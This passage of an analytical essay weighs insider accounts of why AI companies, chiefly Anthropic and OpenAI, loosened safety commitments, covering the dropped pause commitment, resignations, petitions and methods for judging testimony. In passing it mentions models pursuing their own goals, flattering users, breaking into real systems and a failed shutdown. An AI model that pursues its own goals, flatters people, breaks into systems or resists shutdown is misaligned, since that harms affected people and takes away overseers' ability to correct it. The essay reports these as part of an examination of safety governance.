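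Karnofsky's admission about pressure is more damaging to Anthropic than Kaplan's about competition, because it makes the company's past safety findings less credible. In February, for example, Anthropic hesitantly judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell below the entry-level researcher threshold. Had the model crossed it, the old policy would have required the company to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of models pursuing their own goals. The finding may well have been right, but at about the same time Karnofsky, who was leading the policy work, was saying that staff felt pressure to reach findings like this one.

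Another commenter, aysja, objected that if the threat of a pause tempted a company to understate its risks, people should doubt its ability to govern itself. Anthropic had responded by removing the threat. Karnofsky replied that he meant psychological pressure, not orders from executives, and that feeling it did not imply a failure of governance. His distinction is fair, but staff who want their company to succeed can reach convenient conclusions without any instructions. The new policy should reduce the temptation, because admitting a high risk no longer forces a pause, but some will remain because Anthropic still has customers and regulators to reassure.

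### Whether the promise was ever a commitment

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and was Karnofsky's most persistent critic, agreed with him that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he thought Anthropic had broken a promise and should be held to account. He said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would stop the company from changing its mind later, and that some had said Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers.

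Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment stress-testing, assured a critic that Anthropic would develop halting conditions. The critic had complained that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic had evidently not read the document. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, he said he had only been describing the limits the earlier version set, not promising that Anthropic would never change them.

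Habryka compared this to a website that assures a worried user that its privacy policy forbids sharing private messages, then rewrites the policy and shares them. Hubinger's defense is consistent with his wording, but the critic had asked when Anthropic would *actually* pause, and an honest answer had to include the chance that the company would change the rule first. Hubinger did accept that people should now put less faith in such policies, because their value had depended on governments turning them into law.

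Karnofsky addressed why anyone should make commitments that they can revise at any time. He said "we can revise anytime" was not remotely accurate, since this revision had taken a year of sustained effort. He wanted revising the policy to remain somewhat difficult, but less difficult than it had been this time. Another commenter, I.M.J. McInnis, replied that this amounted to saying the commitments had been inconvenient to revise and should become more convenient.

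Karnofsky is right that a rule can bind without being permanent. A policy that takes a year to change would stop a company from scrapping a safeguard the week before a launch. But the pause commitment was meant to apply when powerful models arrived, which Anthropic's leaders thought might happen within two years. A one-year delay offers little protection against a danger people can see two years ahead. Karnofsky himself argued for acting early, writing that a revision at the last possible moment would send a worse signal and that this moment could come soon.

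Thomas conceded more than his colleagues. He wrote that the original text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented a "much more ironclad" commitment than the new policy reflects. He said this showed "pretty poor judgement" and that he was among those at fault. He still worked at Anthropic and supported the new policy, so he had little to gain by exaggerating the old promise, which makes his statement the best evidence that outsiders had not simply misread it.

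Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at Cambridge, asked when Anthropic had decided that its commitments depended on a favorable environment. Thomas said there had been no such moment. Early discussion of something like version 3.0 was widely accessible to staff by January 2025, and many could see drafts similar to the final text for at least three months before publication. The version Anthropic published in May 2025 still described the RSP as a public commitment. For about a year, outsiders were relying on a promise that the company's own lead on the policy was trying to remove. When a company repeats a promise that is under serious internal review, readers will overestimate how firm it is, though Anthropic had no duty to announce every internal proposal, and this one might have failed.

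### Disagreement inside Anthropic

The Anthropic employees Mowshowitz quotes on the change were all current staff, and none opposed it. Thomas came closest to dissent, describing "something like mourning or grief" for the spirit of the first version. He said he could name three significant complaints about the new one, but did not list them there.

Karnofsky gave a second-hand account of a more substantial disagreement among colleagues over whether the Roadmap would push people as hard as a policy that threatened to stop training. He thought it would, because in his experience the threat of a pause was not what had made the old policy work. He said staff across the company had improved the filters against biological weapons because leaders had publicly declared the goal and because anyone whose decision endangered it could expect trouble.

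Karnofsky's account is useful testimony about how such policies affect a large company, and he attended many of the relevant meetings. But the pause commitment was in force throughout the example he gave, so he could not see how hard people would have worked without it. He also wrote before Anthropic disclosed that the same filters had been off on its contractors' platforms for almost a year.

Chris Painter of METR, which had helped Karnofsky develop the original idea, told Time that he liked the emphasis on public reporting but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger might rise gradually and never set off an alarm. Thomas hoped outsiders would now argue about whether Anthropic's plans were good instead of whether it had kept to its rules.

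### GovAI's change of mind

In an analysis published by GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund described their first reaction as "rather negative". They worried that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also thought a real pause would have been a stronger public signal of danger than a Risk Report admitting high risk.

They became more positive about the policy after studying it more closely. They considered three options for a company that could not build the required safeguards in time. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep its promise to pause and then invoke the exception for rivals, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer more transparency. They preferred the last option, and especially valued the Risk Reports because the reports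 cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

GovAI's conclusion depends heavily on its prior belief that Anthropic would probably never have paused. If that is right, the company lost little by giving up the promise and gained some honesty. Someone who thought there was a one-in-five chance of a real pause at a critical moment would see a much greater loss. Karnofsky's account supports GovAI's view, since he wrote that he did not believe any frontier company would pause significantly on its own because of such a policy.

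GovAI's two analysts also thought that Anthropic's own argument, that no company can act alone, implied it should campaign hard for rules that bind everyone, and that its efforts fell short of this. They suggested further promises that would have been little burden, such as minimum staffing for the safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. They also noted that the new policy dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from its risk categories without explanation. Competition does not obviously explain that change, and GovAI guessed that Anthropic no longer thought these risks likely to lead to catastrophe.

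GovAI's favorable view is evidence about whether the policy is sensible, but not about why Anthropic adopted it. Like other outsiders, Williams and Freund had to rely on the published policy and Karnofsky's post for the company's reasons.

### Sharma's resignation letter

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned on February 9, 2026, fifteen days before version 3.0 appeared. In a letter to colleagues, which he also posted, he wrote that "the world is in peril" not just from AI or bioweapons but from a series of interconnected crises (Hawley, 2026, *A 'World in Peril'*). He also wrote that humanity was nearing a threshold where its wisdom must grow along with its capacity to affect the world (Business Today, 2026).

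In his resignation letter, Sharma described how hard it was to let values govern actions and mentioned pressures to "set aside what matters most", as quoted by TinyFish. He also listed his work at Anthropic, including research on AI systems that flatter their users and defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism, as summarized in Particle News' *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Mrinank Sharma Resigns After Public ‘World In Peril’ Warning*. The letter does not mention the RSP or the pause commitment.

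NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026) reported that many AI researchers and commentators suggested compromises on safety had prompted his exit. When Anthropic dropped the pause commitment two weeks later, it was natural to read the letter as an early warning.

Sharma may well have known about the coming change, since by Thomas's account drafts had been widely visible for months. If it troubled him, he could hardly have said so on February 9 without revealing an unpublished policy, so the fact that his letter doesn't mention it is weak evidence that he approved. But someone who was just tired of working at a fast-growing company could have written the same sentence about pressures. The letter supports the claim that a senior safety researcher felt a conflict between Anthropic's values and its conduct, but it doesn't connect that conflict to a specific decision.

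Fortune (2026) reported that the letter drew about 1 million views in 48 hours, a large audience for a text with so few specifics. Jacob Coxon's resignation post later that year drew more than 100 million.

### The Pentagon dispute and fundraising

Anthropic published version 3.0 in the same week as a confrontation with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, and met officials about the dispute the same day. Journalists noted the coincidence but could not say whether the two were connected. None of the insiders who explained the policy change linked it to the dispute.

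The dispute over how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's models is unlikely to have caused the rewrite, because Karnofsky began pushing for the changes a year earlier and drafts had circulated since at least the previous autumn. The dispute could have affected the timing of the board's vote, since Mowshowitz confirmed that the board had approved the changes only "very recently". But dropping the pause commitment would not have settled the dispute, because the commitment concerned when Anthropic could build models.

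Fundraising is harder to rule out as a motive. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it plausible, but could not confirm, that Anthropic had used its commitments to attract safety-conscious investors. Thomas declined to comment on "internal fundraising considerations" but pointed out that Anthropic's first large funding round came well before the RSP existed. Employees rarely discuss such matters in public, so his refusal reveals little. The exchange was also about whether making the promise had helped Anthropic raise money, not whether dropping it did.

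A commenter on Karnofsky's post complained that people had written at length about the decision without mentioning money. Chief executive Dario Amodei stood to become a billionaire when Anthropic went public, and so did Karnofsky through his marriage to Daniela Amodei, the company's president. This is a serious conflict of interest, relevant to weighing his account, but it does not show that he was insincere. He had argued since 2023, more than a year before he joined Anthropic, that such policies needed exceptions for competition. The wealth matters more for the question of why the company's leaders found his arguments persuasive in 2026, which he cannot answer for them.

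### Competition as an admission and an excuse

Anthropic's statement that competition drove the change seems to go against its own interest. The company had built its reputation on being more careful than its rivals, and it conceded that their behavior had led it to drop its best-known promise. It could have said only that better science had made the old rules obsolete. The concession makes it very likely that competition was a real consideration, which nobody in the debate denies.

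But competition is also the most acceptable reason Anthropic could have given, because it puts much of the blame on other companies and governments and makes staying in the race sound like a duty. When Kaplan said that stopping would help no one, he was in effect admitting that Anthropic will not accept the disadvantages of pausing alone. His defense, that nobody would benefit if it did, is only a prediction.

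The explanation also leaves out the money Anthropic would lose by falling behind. In the policy, Anthropic wrote that a developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit, but didn't mention that the same pause would also reduce its sales, its valuation and the value of its employees' shares. An executive could sincerely believe the argument about safety research and still find it easier to believe because of the money.

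Karnofsky, who led the policy rewrite, wrote that companies should aim for the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". He said Anthropic should balance safety against business needs in a fairly normal way, because otherwise it would not stay competitive, and argued that this was the best way to reduce risk overall. His account still describes the commercial trade-off more frankly than Anthropic's published reasons do. It appeared in a long post for committed readers, partly in a footnote, where he had less need to protect Anthropic's image.

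McInnis argued that Anthropic could not treat the lack of political will as outside its control, because Amodei had publicly disparaged the idea of a pause. If competition was the real obstacle, the company should have been telling the public that a coordinated pause was possible and desirable. Later in 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, which fits Anthropic's stated rationale better than his earlier writing did, though by then the models were more dangerous and the politics had changed.

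The policy contains a more direct test of whether Anthropic dropped its promise because of competition. If it did, it should still act as the old policy required when competition is not a threat, and it has promised to do so if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model. But Anthropic decides for itself whether it has such a lead, and finding that it does would oblige it to delay a valuable product. Its staff would then be under pressure to find that a rival was close behind, much as Karnofsky once felt pressure to find that the models were not dangerous.

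## Who speaks and who stays silent

The Anthropic employees who publicly explained the end of the pause commitment all supported the decision, some with regret. Most of the people who have publicly explained OpenAI's decisions are critics who had left the company. Neither group is a fair sample of its company, and this selection bias gives outsiders a distorted picture even if every speaker tells the truth.

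### From hiring to the witness list

Hiring influences who speaks out, because companies often fill safety jobs with people who already worry about advanced AI. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026 are typical. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues wrote that Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, Jasmine Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute, and Tomek Korbak had worked on alignment at Anthropic. People with these backgrounds notice shortcuts that a product engineer might miss. They may also be quicker to see an ambiguous decision, such as a shorter test, as negligence, and they know people at outside safety groups they can tell.

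In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in April, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained. He described colleagues "individually giving up" but could not speak for everyone who had left. He made his estimate from outside the company, and it depends on whose work counts as AGI safety. Some who stayed had moved to other teams where they could continue similar projects. OpenAI defended its safety record in its reply to Goldman but gave no figure of its own.

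Suppose that 15 of the original 30 thought OpenAI was reckless, and that 12 of those 15 were among the 14 who left. A reporter who interviewed everyone who left would find that 86% thought OpenAI was reckless, while a survey of those who stayed would find 19%. The share before anyone left was 50%, and nobody had changed their mind. Kokotajlo thought the views of those who stay also shift, because the majority and the incentives inside a company shape what seems reasonable there.

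Many people who leave with complaints never publish them. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, quit OpenAI after accusing it, in an internal message to colleagues, of turning his team into a propaganda arm, according to Futurism's *Doom and Gloom*. Outsiders know of the complaint only because the message became public.

Reporters choose among the people who are willing to talk. A tester who thinks the testing schedule was fine has little reason to call a newspaper, and a story about adequate testing would have few readers. Still, The Washington Post also quoted someone who defended the GPT-4o schedule.

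Lawmakers tend to call people the press has already covered. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) named three former insiders whom the City Council expected on October 5: Coxon, Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind. None is known for writing a safety framework. David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's framework, was not on the list and had published his resignation essay only two days earlier. Anthropic planned to send the head of the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, and the other companies chose policy staff.

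### The number of speakers

The accounts of OpenAI come from small groups:

| Account | Speakers from OpenAI | Possible comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for Superalignment, 2024 | Half a dozen anonymous sources | A team of about 25 |
| GPT-4o tests, 2024 | Three anonymous critics and one defender | Testing staff, number unknown |
| Right to Warn letter, 2024 | 11, of whom 4 still worked there | All current and former staff |
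| o3 tests, 2025 | Eight anonymous sources | Testing staff, number unknown |
| Brief in Musk's lawsuit, 2025 | 12 former employees | All former staff |
| Letter on the dismissals, 2026 | 3 | About 200 safety staff |

These numbers cannot be added together because they count some people more than once. Kokotajlo signed both the 2024 letter and the 2025 brief and also gave interviews, and the anonymous sources may overlap too. The figure of 200 comes from the director Zico Kolter, who was counting everyone who worked on safety, including the safety of current products, so it doesn't show that OpenAI rebuilt the group Kokotajlo had described.

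The Superalignment account has the best coverage of insiders. If all six sources belonged to the team, about a quarter of its members told the same story, which is hard to dismiss as the view of a few disgruntled people. But Fortune described them only as familiar with the team's work. For the tests, nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the eight sources were most of the testers or a small minority. Even a small minority can be right about how many days a test took, because a single person can know the dates. The number of sources matters more for claims about morale or culture, where colleagues can honestly disagree.

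### The Pacing the Frontier petition

Far more current staff signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition that appeared on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed within about a day, and Willison later gave the total as 1,324. By October, 394 OpenAI employees had signed, according to Korbak and colleagues.

The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the ability to slow down later, not a pause. They argued that AI might soon automate AI research and progress faster than people could understand or control. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

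The petition is good evidence that many insiders feel competitive pressure, but it does not connect that pressure to a change in any company's safety policy. It also does not independently confirm Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pause commitment, because Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei signed it, and Kaplan had already given competition as a reason in February.

The signatures were not acts of dissent either. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the effort, and that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen, signed. An OpenAI employee risked very little by joining them. Signing the 2024 letter was riskier, and all four current employees who did so withheld their names. The 394 signatures therefore can't be counted as complaints about OpenAI, and the small number of public critics doesn't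 show that everyone else was content.

Signing took more nerve at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg published an objection the same day, calling talk of AI doom and centralized regulation the greater danger. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed anyway. Huxiu reported that some critics suspected companies losing their lead wanted to change the rules through regulation. That suspicion is harder to apply to Zhao, who contradicted his chief executive.

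### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Six weeks after the petition, Jacob Coxon drew far more attention than all its signers. On September 8, 2026, the 27-year-old researcher announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), he thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first".

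Coxon had little opportunity to see why either company changed its safety policy. He had been at Anthropic for four months, so he arrived after it dropped the pause commitment in February. He was at OpenAI when it revised its framework in April 2025, but he was training models rather than writing policy. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that in the future a company under pressure to race would "have to cut corners".

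That concession is more useful than the posts themselves. It weakened a message that was bringing him enormous attention, so he is less likely to have been exaggerating what he had seen. It does little to show whether Anthropic had cut corners, since a pretraining researcher would not normally see safety reviews or board discussions. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* also noted that he had called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, but not fake.

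Anthropic answered that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities and to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which City AM described as setting out when to slow development. Since February, however, the policy had required a delay only in narrow circumstances. Amodei later told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) notes that Amodei and Jacob Coxon agreed about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei wanted to pace development without halting training.

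Coxon's colleagues said more about motive than he did. Evan Hubinger wrote that he personally put the risk of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10%. Another Anthropic researcher, Marks, wrote in a personal capacity that developers continue despite the risk because of "commercial incentives" and a belief that they are racing less responsible rivals. Marks was explaining why companies in general keep building, not why Anthropic's board changed a particular rule, but he named the commercial motive that Anthropic left out of its explanation of version 3.0 of its policy.

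Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, by paddo's count, against 6 million for Jan Leike's resignation in 2024. Paddo credited the replies from current staff, which made one man's claim seem closer to an admission. Nathan Lambert, on Interconnects, thought the resignation was ordinary but the climate had changed. Both explanations are plausible after a summer in which models from both companies had broken into real systems. Planning may also have helped, since the Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted. The size of the audience had nothing to do with the amount of evidence. Leike had a much smaller audience, but his claim that his team had struggled for computing power could be checked against budgets.

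Congress paid attention too, but a senior Democrat, quoted anonymously in Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026), said, "I think he's wrong," and added that extreme predictions usually undermine the credibility of the people who make them.

### Why most accounts concern OpenAI

Nolan observed that Anthropic had largely avoided the kind of public rebukes OpenAI attracted. OpenAI probably gave its staff more to complain about, including the computing pledge, the failed firing of Altman and the exit agreements. Several former insiders then testified in court because of Musk's lawsuit.

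Anthropic is also an obvious place for OpenAI's unhappy safety researchers to go. Its founders had left OpenAI, and Leike and Todor Markov later joined them. Leike and Markov could criticize OpenAI without leaving the field, and their new colleagues were likely to sympathize. Someone who finds Anthropic too reckless has fewer alternatives among frontier companies. Coxon said he was leaving the industry, and Sharma wrote that he hoped to study poetry.

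Anthropic's employees also argue with critics on public forums while they still work there. A disagreement that an employee of another company might leak to a reporter can appear as a signed comment and attract much less notice. Press coverage may also lead to more coverage, because unhappy employees learn from each story about OpenAI which reporters to contact, and those reporters already have sources who can confirm details.

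A lack of leaks does not mean nothing went wrong. No insider leaked the failure of Anthropic's filters on its contractor platforms, apparently because nobody who would have leaked it knew about it.

### Accounts from xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Half of xAI's founding team had left by February 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *X-odus*. Jimmy Ba, a cofounder who had led research and safety, thanked Elon Musk in his farewell. Norman Mu, who had led a safety team, wrote in his own farewell that it had been a privilege to see the company through its first Risk Management Framework, xAI's safety framework.

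Two former employees who spoke anonymously to The Verge were much harsher. One called safety a "dead org" at xAI, and the other said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", according to Futurism's *Safety Last*. The second also claimed that Musk was trying to make the Grok chatbot "more unhinged" because he equated safety with censorship. Musk said that some of the departures were part of a restructuring to improve "speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. He also responded to the criticism by saying that safety was everyone's job, MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026) reported.

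"Zero safety" is probably an exaggeration, since Mu's team had produced a framework and trained several models for safety. But Grok generated sexual images of real people without their consent, which makes the general complaint believable. The claim about Musk is harder to judge, because readers don't know whether the source heard Musk say this or inferred it from his decisions.

A lawsuit may eventually provide better evidence than the anonymous sources can. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges that the company fired him in September 2025 for raising concerns about Grok, shortly before he was due to present them to its leaders (Bloomberg, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). Kim has an interest in winning, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over the emails in which managers discussed a dismissal.

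Several Google employees publicly said they had resigned over an April 2026 deal that lets the Pentagon use the company's technology, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, one of them, Turner, describes campaigning unsuccessfully inside the company for restrictions and accuses Google DeepMind of abandoning a promise that its AI would never be used in weapons. That promise was separate from the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy on dangerous capabilities, so his account does not help explain changes to the framework.

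In a longer essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner declined to quote private conversations without permission and told readers to give his descriptions less weight because they could not check them. He added that this meant leaving out material that supported his case. Most former employees who leave out such material don't say so.

Former Meta staff have contributed least. Zuckerberg and his chief scientist disagreed publicly about whether governments should help slow AI, not about how Meta wrote or applied its own safety framework.

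### What a quiet company may be hiding

The number of people who speak out depends on how many safety staff a company has, how many of them are worried, and how likely a worried person is to speak. Each quiet company in this invented comparison differs from the first in only one respect:

| Company | Safety staff | Share worried | Chance that a worried person speaks | Expected speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
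| Many public critics | 200 | 50% | 10% | 10 |
| Quiet because little is wrong | 200 | 5% | 10% | 1 |
| Quiet because secrecy is strict | 200 | 50% | 1% | 1 |
| Quiet because it has few safety staff | 20 | 50% | 10% | 1 |

Outsiders see only the last column. The company with few safety staff may well be the most dangerous of the four, because it has fewer people who could notice a problem.

Other evidence can help distinguish between these explanations. A company could publish how many people work on safety and how many of them leave each year. Its exit agreements would show how much former staff risk by speaking. Outside tests of its models would help to show whether the worry is justified. At xAI, the two anonymous accounts and Grok's public failures make a shortage of safety staff a more likely explanation for the silence than a lack of problems. The evidence on Google DeepMind is less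 clear. Turner and others left and publicly objected to its military work, so its staff are able to speak, which makes their silence about the Frontier Safety Framework somewhat reassuring. But an employee can describe a signed Pentagon deal without revealing much, while a complaint about testing would usually require confidential details.

### The interests of leavers and stayers

Many former employees have some reason to criticize the company they left. Leike and Markov went to a competitor, and Kim is suing. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about advanced AI, so he benefits professionally when people take the danger seriously. Former employees who write books or become speakers would gain from telling the most dramatic version of events. But some of these interests arose after the employees had formed their opinions, as with Kokotajlo, who risked his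 equity before he had an organization to run.

Current employees have more at stake than former employees, and their interests more consistently favor silence. Nolan reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. An employee with shares could lose a great deal if a public complaint led to regulation or a delayed launch. Current employees also need references, promotions and the goodwill of their colleagues.

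Coxon doesn't fit neatly into either group. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, but he still owned shares in OpenAI, and he criticized both companies. Criticizing OpenAI went against his financial interest, and giving up the Anthropic shares makes his sincerity hard to doubt.

Warnings of extinction from current staff are more ambiguous. Some people dismiss them as marketing because they imply that the product is very powerful. Hubinger and Marks were probably sincere, but a general warning does not damage Anthropic the way a specific admission would. Revealing that a model's testers had skipped a test, for example, would not work as advertising.

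### Research on whistleblowers

Researchers have studied whistleblowers' motives more than their accuracy. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample of 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American nonprofit. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes on each case, recording 58 items of information, mostly from interviews and established newspapers.

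At least 87% of the whistleblowers had a moral motive, and money played some part in 27% of cases. Employers or others retaliated in 57% to 67% of cases, and 43% to 57% of the whistleblowers suffered in their careers. At least 90% worked for the organization they reported and understood the general nature and scale of the wrongdoing. Half made their first report to someone outside the organization, and more than 80% had reported to someone outside by their last.

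The study cannot show how often whistleblowers are wrong because the lists contain only successful and famous cases. Someone who made a false accusation, or whom everyone ignored, would probably never have appeared on them. Fame also affects the figure for anonymity, which was only 13%, since it is hard to become a notable whistleblower without a name. Motives are also hard to establish because people like to present themselves as altruistic. Beri and Baker compared several points of view and left items blank when they were unsure, but they had only 30 cases. If those were a random sample, 26 out of 30 would be compatible with a true share from about 70% to 96%.

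In a study of people who had sued drug companies under a law that entitled them to 15% to 25% of the money recovered, the whistleblowers still named integrity, justice and altruism as their main reasons. The New York City Council is considering a proposal to give AI whistleblowers a share of any fines. Critics would use such payments to question whistleblowers' motives, but the drug cases suggest that people who stand to receive a reward can still be sincere.

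Internal hotline records are a better, though still rough, guide to accuracy, because companies record failed complaints as well as successful ones. NAVEX, which runs hotlines for thousands of employers, has in recent years reported that investigators substantiate a little over 40% of the complaints they resolve, and anonymous complaints less often than signed ones. The rest may still be true, since an investigator may lack evidence or may not want to find it. Most of these complaints concern workplace matters such as harassment or theft, so the rate doesn't apply directly to a leak about safety testing.

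Accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch reported in 2020 that companies with more internal complaints in NAVEX's records later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. Employees may complain more where they expect somebody to act, in which case a high number of complaints is a good sign. AI companies have not published comparable figures, so outsiders cannot tell how often, if ever, employees use the anonymous hotline OpenAI set up in 2024.

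## What the accounts show about motives, compared

Without complaint records from the AI companies, outsiders have to weigh each insider account on its own. The last column of this table gives the strongest claim each account supports, whether about an event, pressure or the cause of a decision.

| Case | Kind of account | Speakers' access to the decision | What the company conceded | What others confirmed | Claim reached |
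|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o tests, 2024 | Anonymous critics and one defender | The defender discussed the schedule with leaders | A one-week test on a tight schedule | Nothing from outside OpenAI | Event and pressure |
| Superalignment computing power, 2024 | Anonymous sources, signed resignation | Knew of refused requests, not the leaders' discussions | No figures | A later press report of 1% to 2% | Event |
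| o3 tests, 2025 | Eight anonymous sources | At least one worked on the tests | Faster testing, through automation | Gaps in OpenAI's published results | Event and pressure |
| Preparedness team, 2026 | Anonymous sources | Unknown | A change of structure, not the end of the team | The team lost its head | Event, in dispute |
| Robinson's resignation, 2026 | Signed essay | Led the drafting of the 2025 framework | Did not dispute his facts | OpenAI's own report of the failed shutdown | Event and pressure |
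| Dismissals, 2026 | Signed letter | Knew their own conduct, not OpenAI's discussions | The dismissals, not the alleged reason | Nothing | Event |
| Musk's lawsuit, 2026 | Sworn testimony | Some held senior posts during the 2025 revision | Little | Microsoft's admission about India, Brockman's journal | Event, and motive for OpenAI's structure only |
| Anthropic's lapses, 2024 and 2026 | Self-reports | Full internal records | The lapses | Nothing on the lapses themselves | Event |
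| End of Anthropic's pause commitment, 2026 | Signed posts and interviews | Karnofsky led the rewrite | Competition was one reason | The old and new texts | Cause, in part |

In most of these cases the company conceded that the events happened. The clearest exception is Microsoft, which falsely denied that it had tested GPT-4 in India. Companies and their critics usually argued about narrower questions, such as whether a week of tests was enough or whether specialists under different managers still make up a team. Outsiders have good reason to believe an insider who gives specific dates, budgets or refusals.

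The cases differ mainly in how close the speakers were to the decision. OpenAI's testers and researchers were affected by decisions that other people made, and most of those who spoke opposed those decisions. At Anthropic, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, and Jared Kaplan, a senior executive, both defended the result. The end of the pause commitment is therefore the only change to a written safety policy that named participants have explained at length, and they had an interest in justifying it. David Robinson helped draft the 2025 revision of OpenAI's framework and was willing to criticize the company, but he wrote about its working habits rather than the framework.

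### Comparing rival explanations

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how far an account should move an outsider's opinion. In its simplest form it is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how strongly the outsider favored one explanation over another before hearing the account, and the posterior odds are how strongly they favor it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the account is under the first explanation than under the second. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a probability of 75%.

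Political scientists apply this rule to single events such as wars and tax reforms. *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) advises researchers to compare an explanation with specific rivals, not just with its denial. "Competition was not the reason" covers so many possibilities that nobody could estimate how likely a particular leak would be if it were true. For mixed motives, the paper suggests a scale. The scale for the pause commitment could run from "predominantly competition" through "both equally" to "predominantly learning that the rule did not work". Karnofsky put design flaws first but also thought it useless to slow down alone, so his account falls somewhere between the middle and the learning end.

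The two also treat testimony as the fact that a certain person said a certain thing. In their example, a president's adviser says that congress agreed to a pension reform after the president appealed to the public. If the president's chief of staff had bribed congress, the adviser might well tell the same story. Researchers therefore can't judge the adviser's reliability before they weigh the explanations, because it depends on which explanation is true. Executives' accounts present the same difficulty, since an executive who feared a reckless rival and one who mainly wanted to protect sales would both have had reason to tell a reporter that competitors were racing ahead.

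### Four kinds of test

Finding a piece of evidence can matter more than not finding it, or less. Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) classifies tests of an explanation by whether their predictions are certain and whether they are unique. A prediction is certain if it must hold when the explanation is true, and unique if no other explanation makes it.

A straw-in-the-wind test looks for evidence that an explanation doesn't guarantee and that other explanations could also produce, so the result only slightly changes how likely the explanation is. The complaints about o3, which appeared days before OpenAI revised its framework, are evidence of this kind, as is Mrinank Sharma's resignation letter, written two weeks before Anthropic dropped the pause commitment.

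A hoop test can rule out a theory that fails it but gives little support to one that passes. In Van Evera's example, a murder suspect is cleared because he was in another state. The theory that Anthropic rewrote its policy because of its dispute with the Pentagon fails a hoop test, since Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for a year. The theory that OpenAI will release a model whatever its tests show also fails, because the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The theory that competition led Anthropic to end its pause commitment passes, since Anthropic had close rivals, but this gives it little support because every other large developer had them too.

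Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, but failing the test does little to weaken it. The closest evidence in these cases is Greg Brockman's journal entry about money, but it concerned OpenAI's structure. The best candidate for a decision about safety comes from two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring and were reportedly told that the models had to ship on time. So far, outsiders know about this reply only from lawmakers citing a newspaper. An email containing it would be strong evidence of why monitoring was weak, but not of why OpenAI rewrote a policy.

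A doubly decisive test settles the question whichever way it comes out, as security film showing bank robbers' faces does. None of the cases has produced such a test, and even a complete set of board minutes might not provide one.

Fairfield and Charman consider these categories unnecessary because the strength of evidence varies by degree. They measure its weight in decibels, as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 10 is 10 decibels, and a ratio of 1,000 is 30, roughly the level at which they would call evidence decisive. They criticize another scholar's example of a smoking gun because its evidence was only four times as likely under one explanation as under the other, or 6 decibels. By their standard, insiders at the AI companies have not yet produced a smoking gun about any change to a safety framework.

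### Eight testers and an executive

In a hypothetical example, a company has rewritten its safety framework, and an outsider thinks it equally likely that the main reason was competition or that the main reason was learning that the rule did not work.

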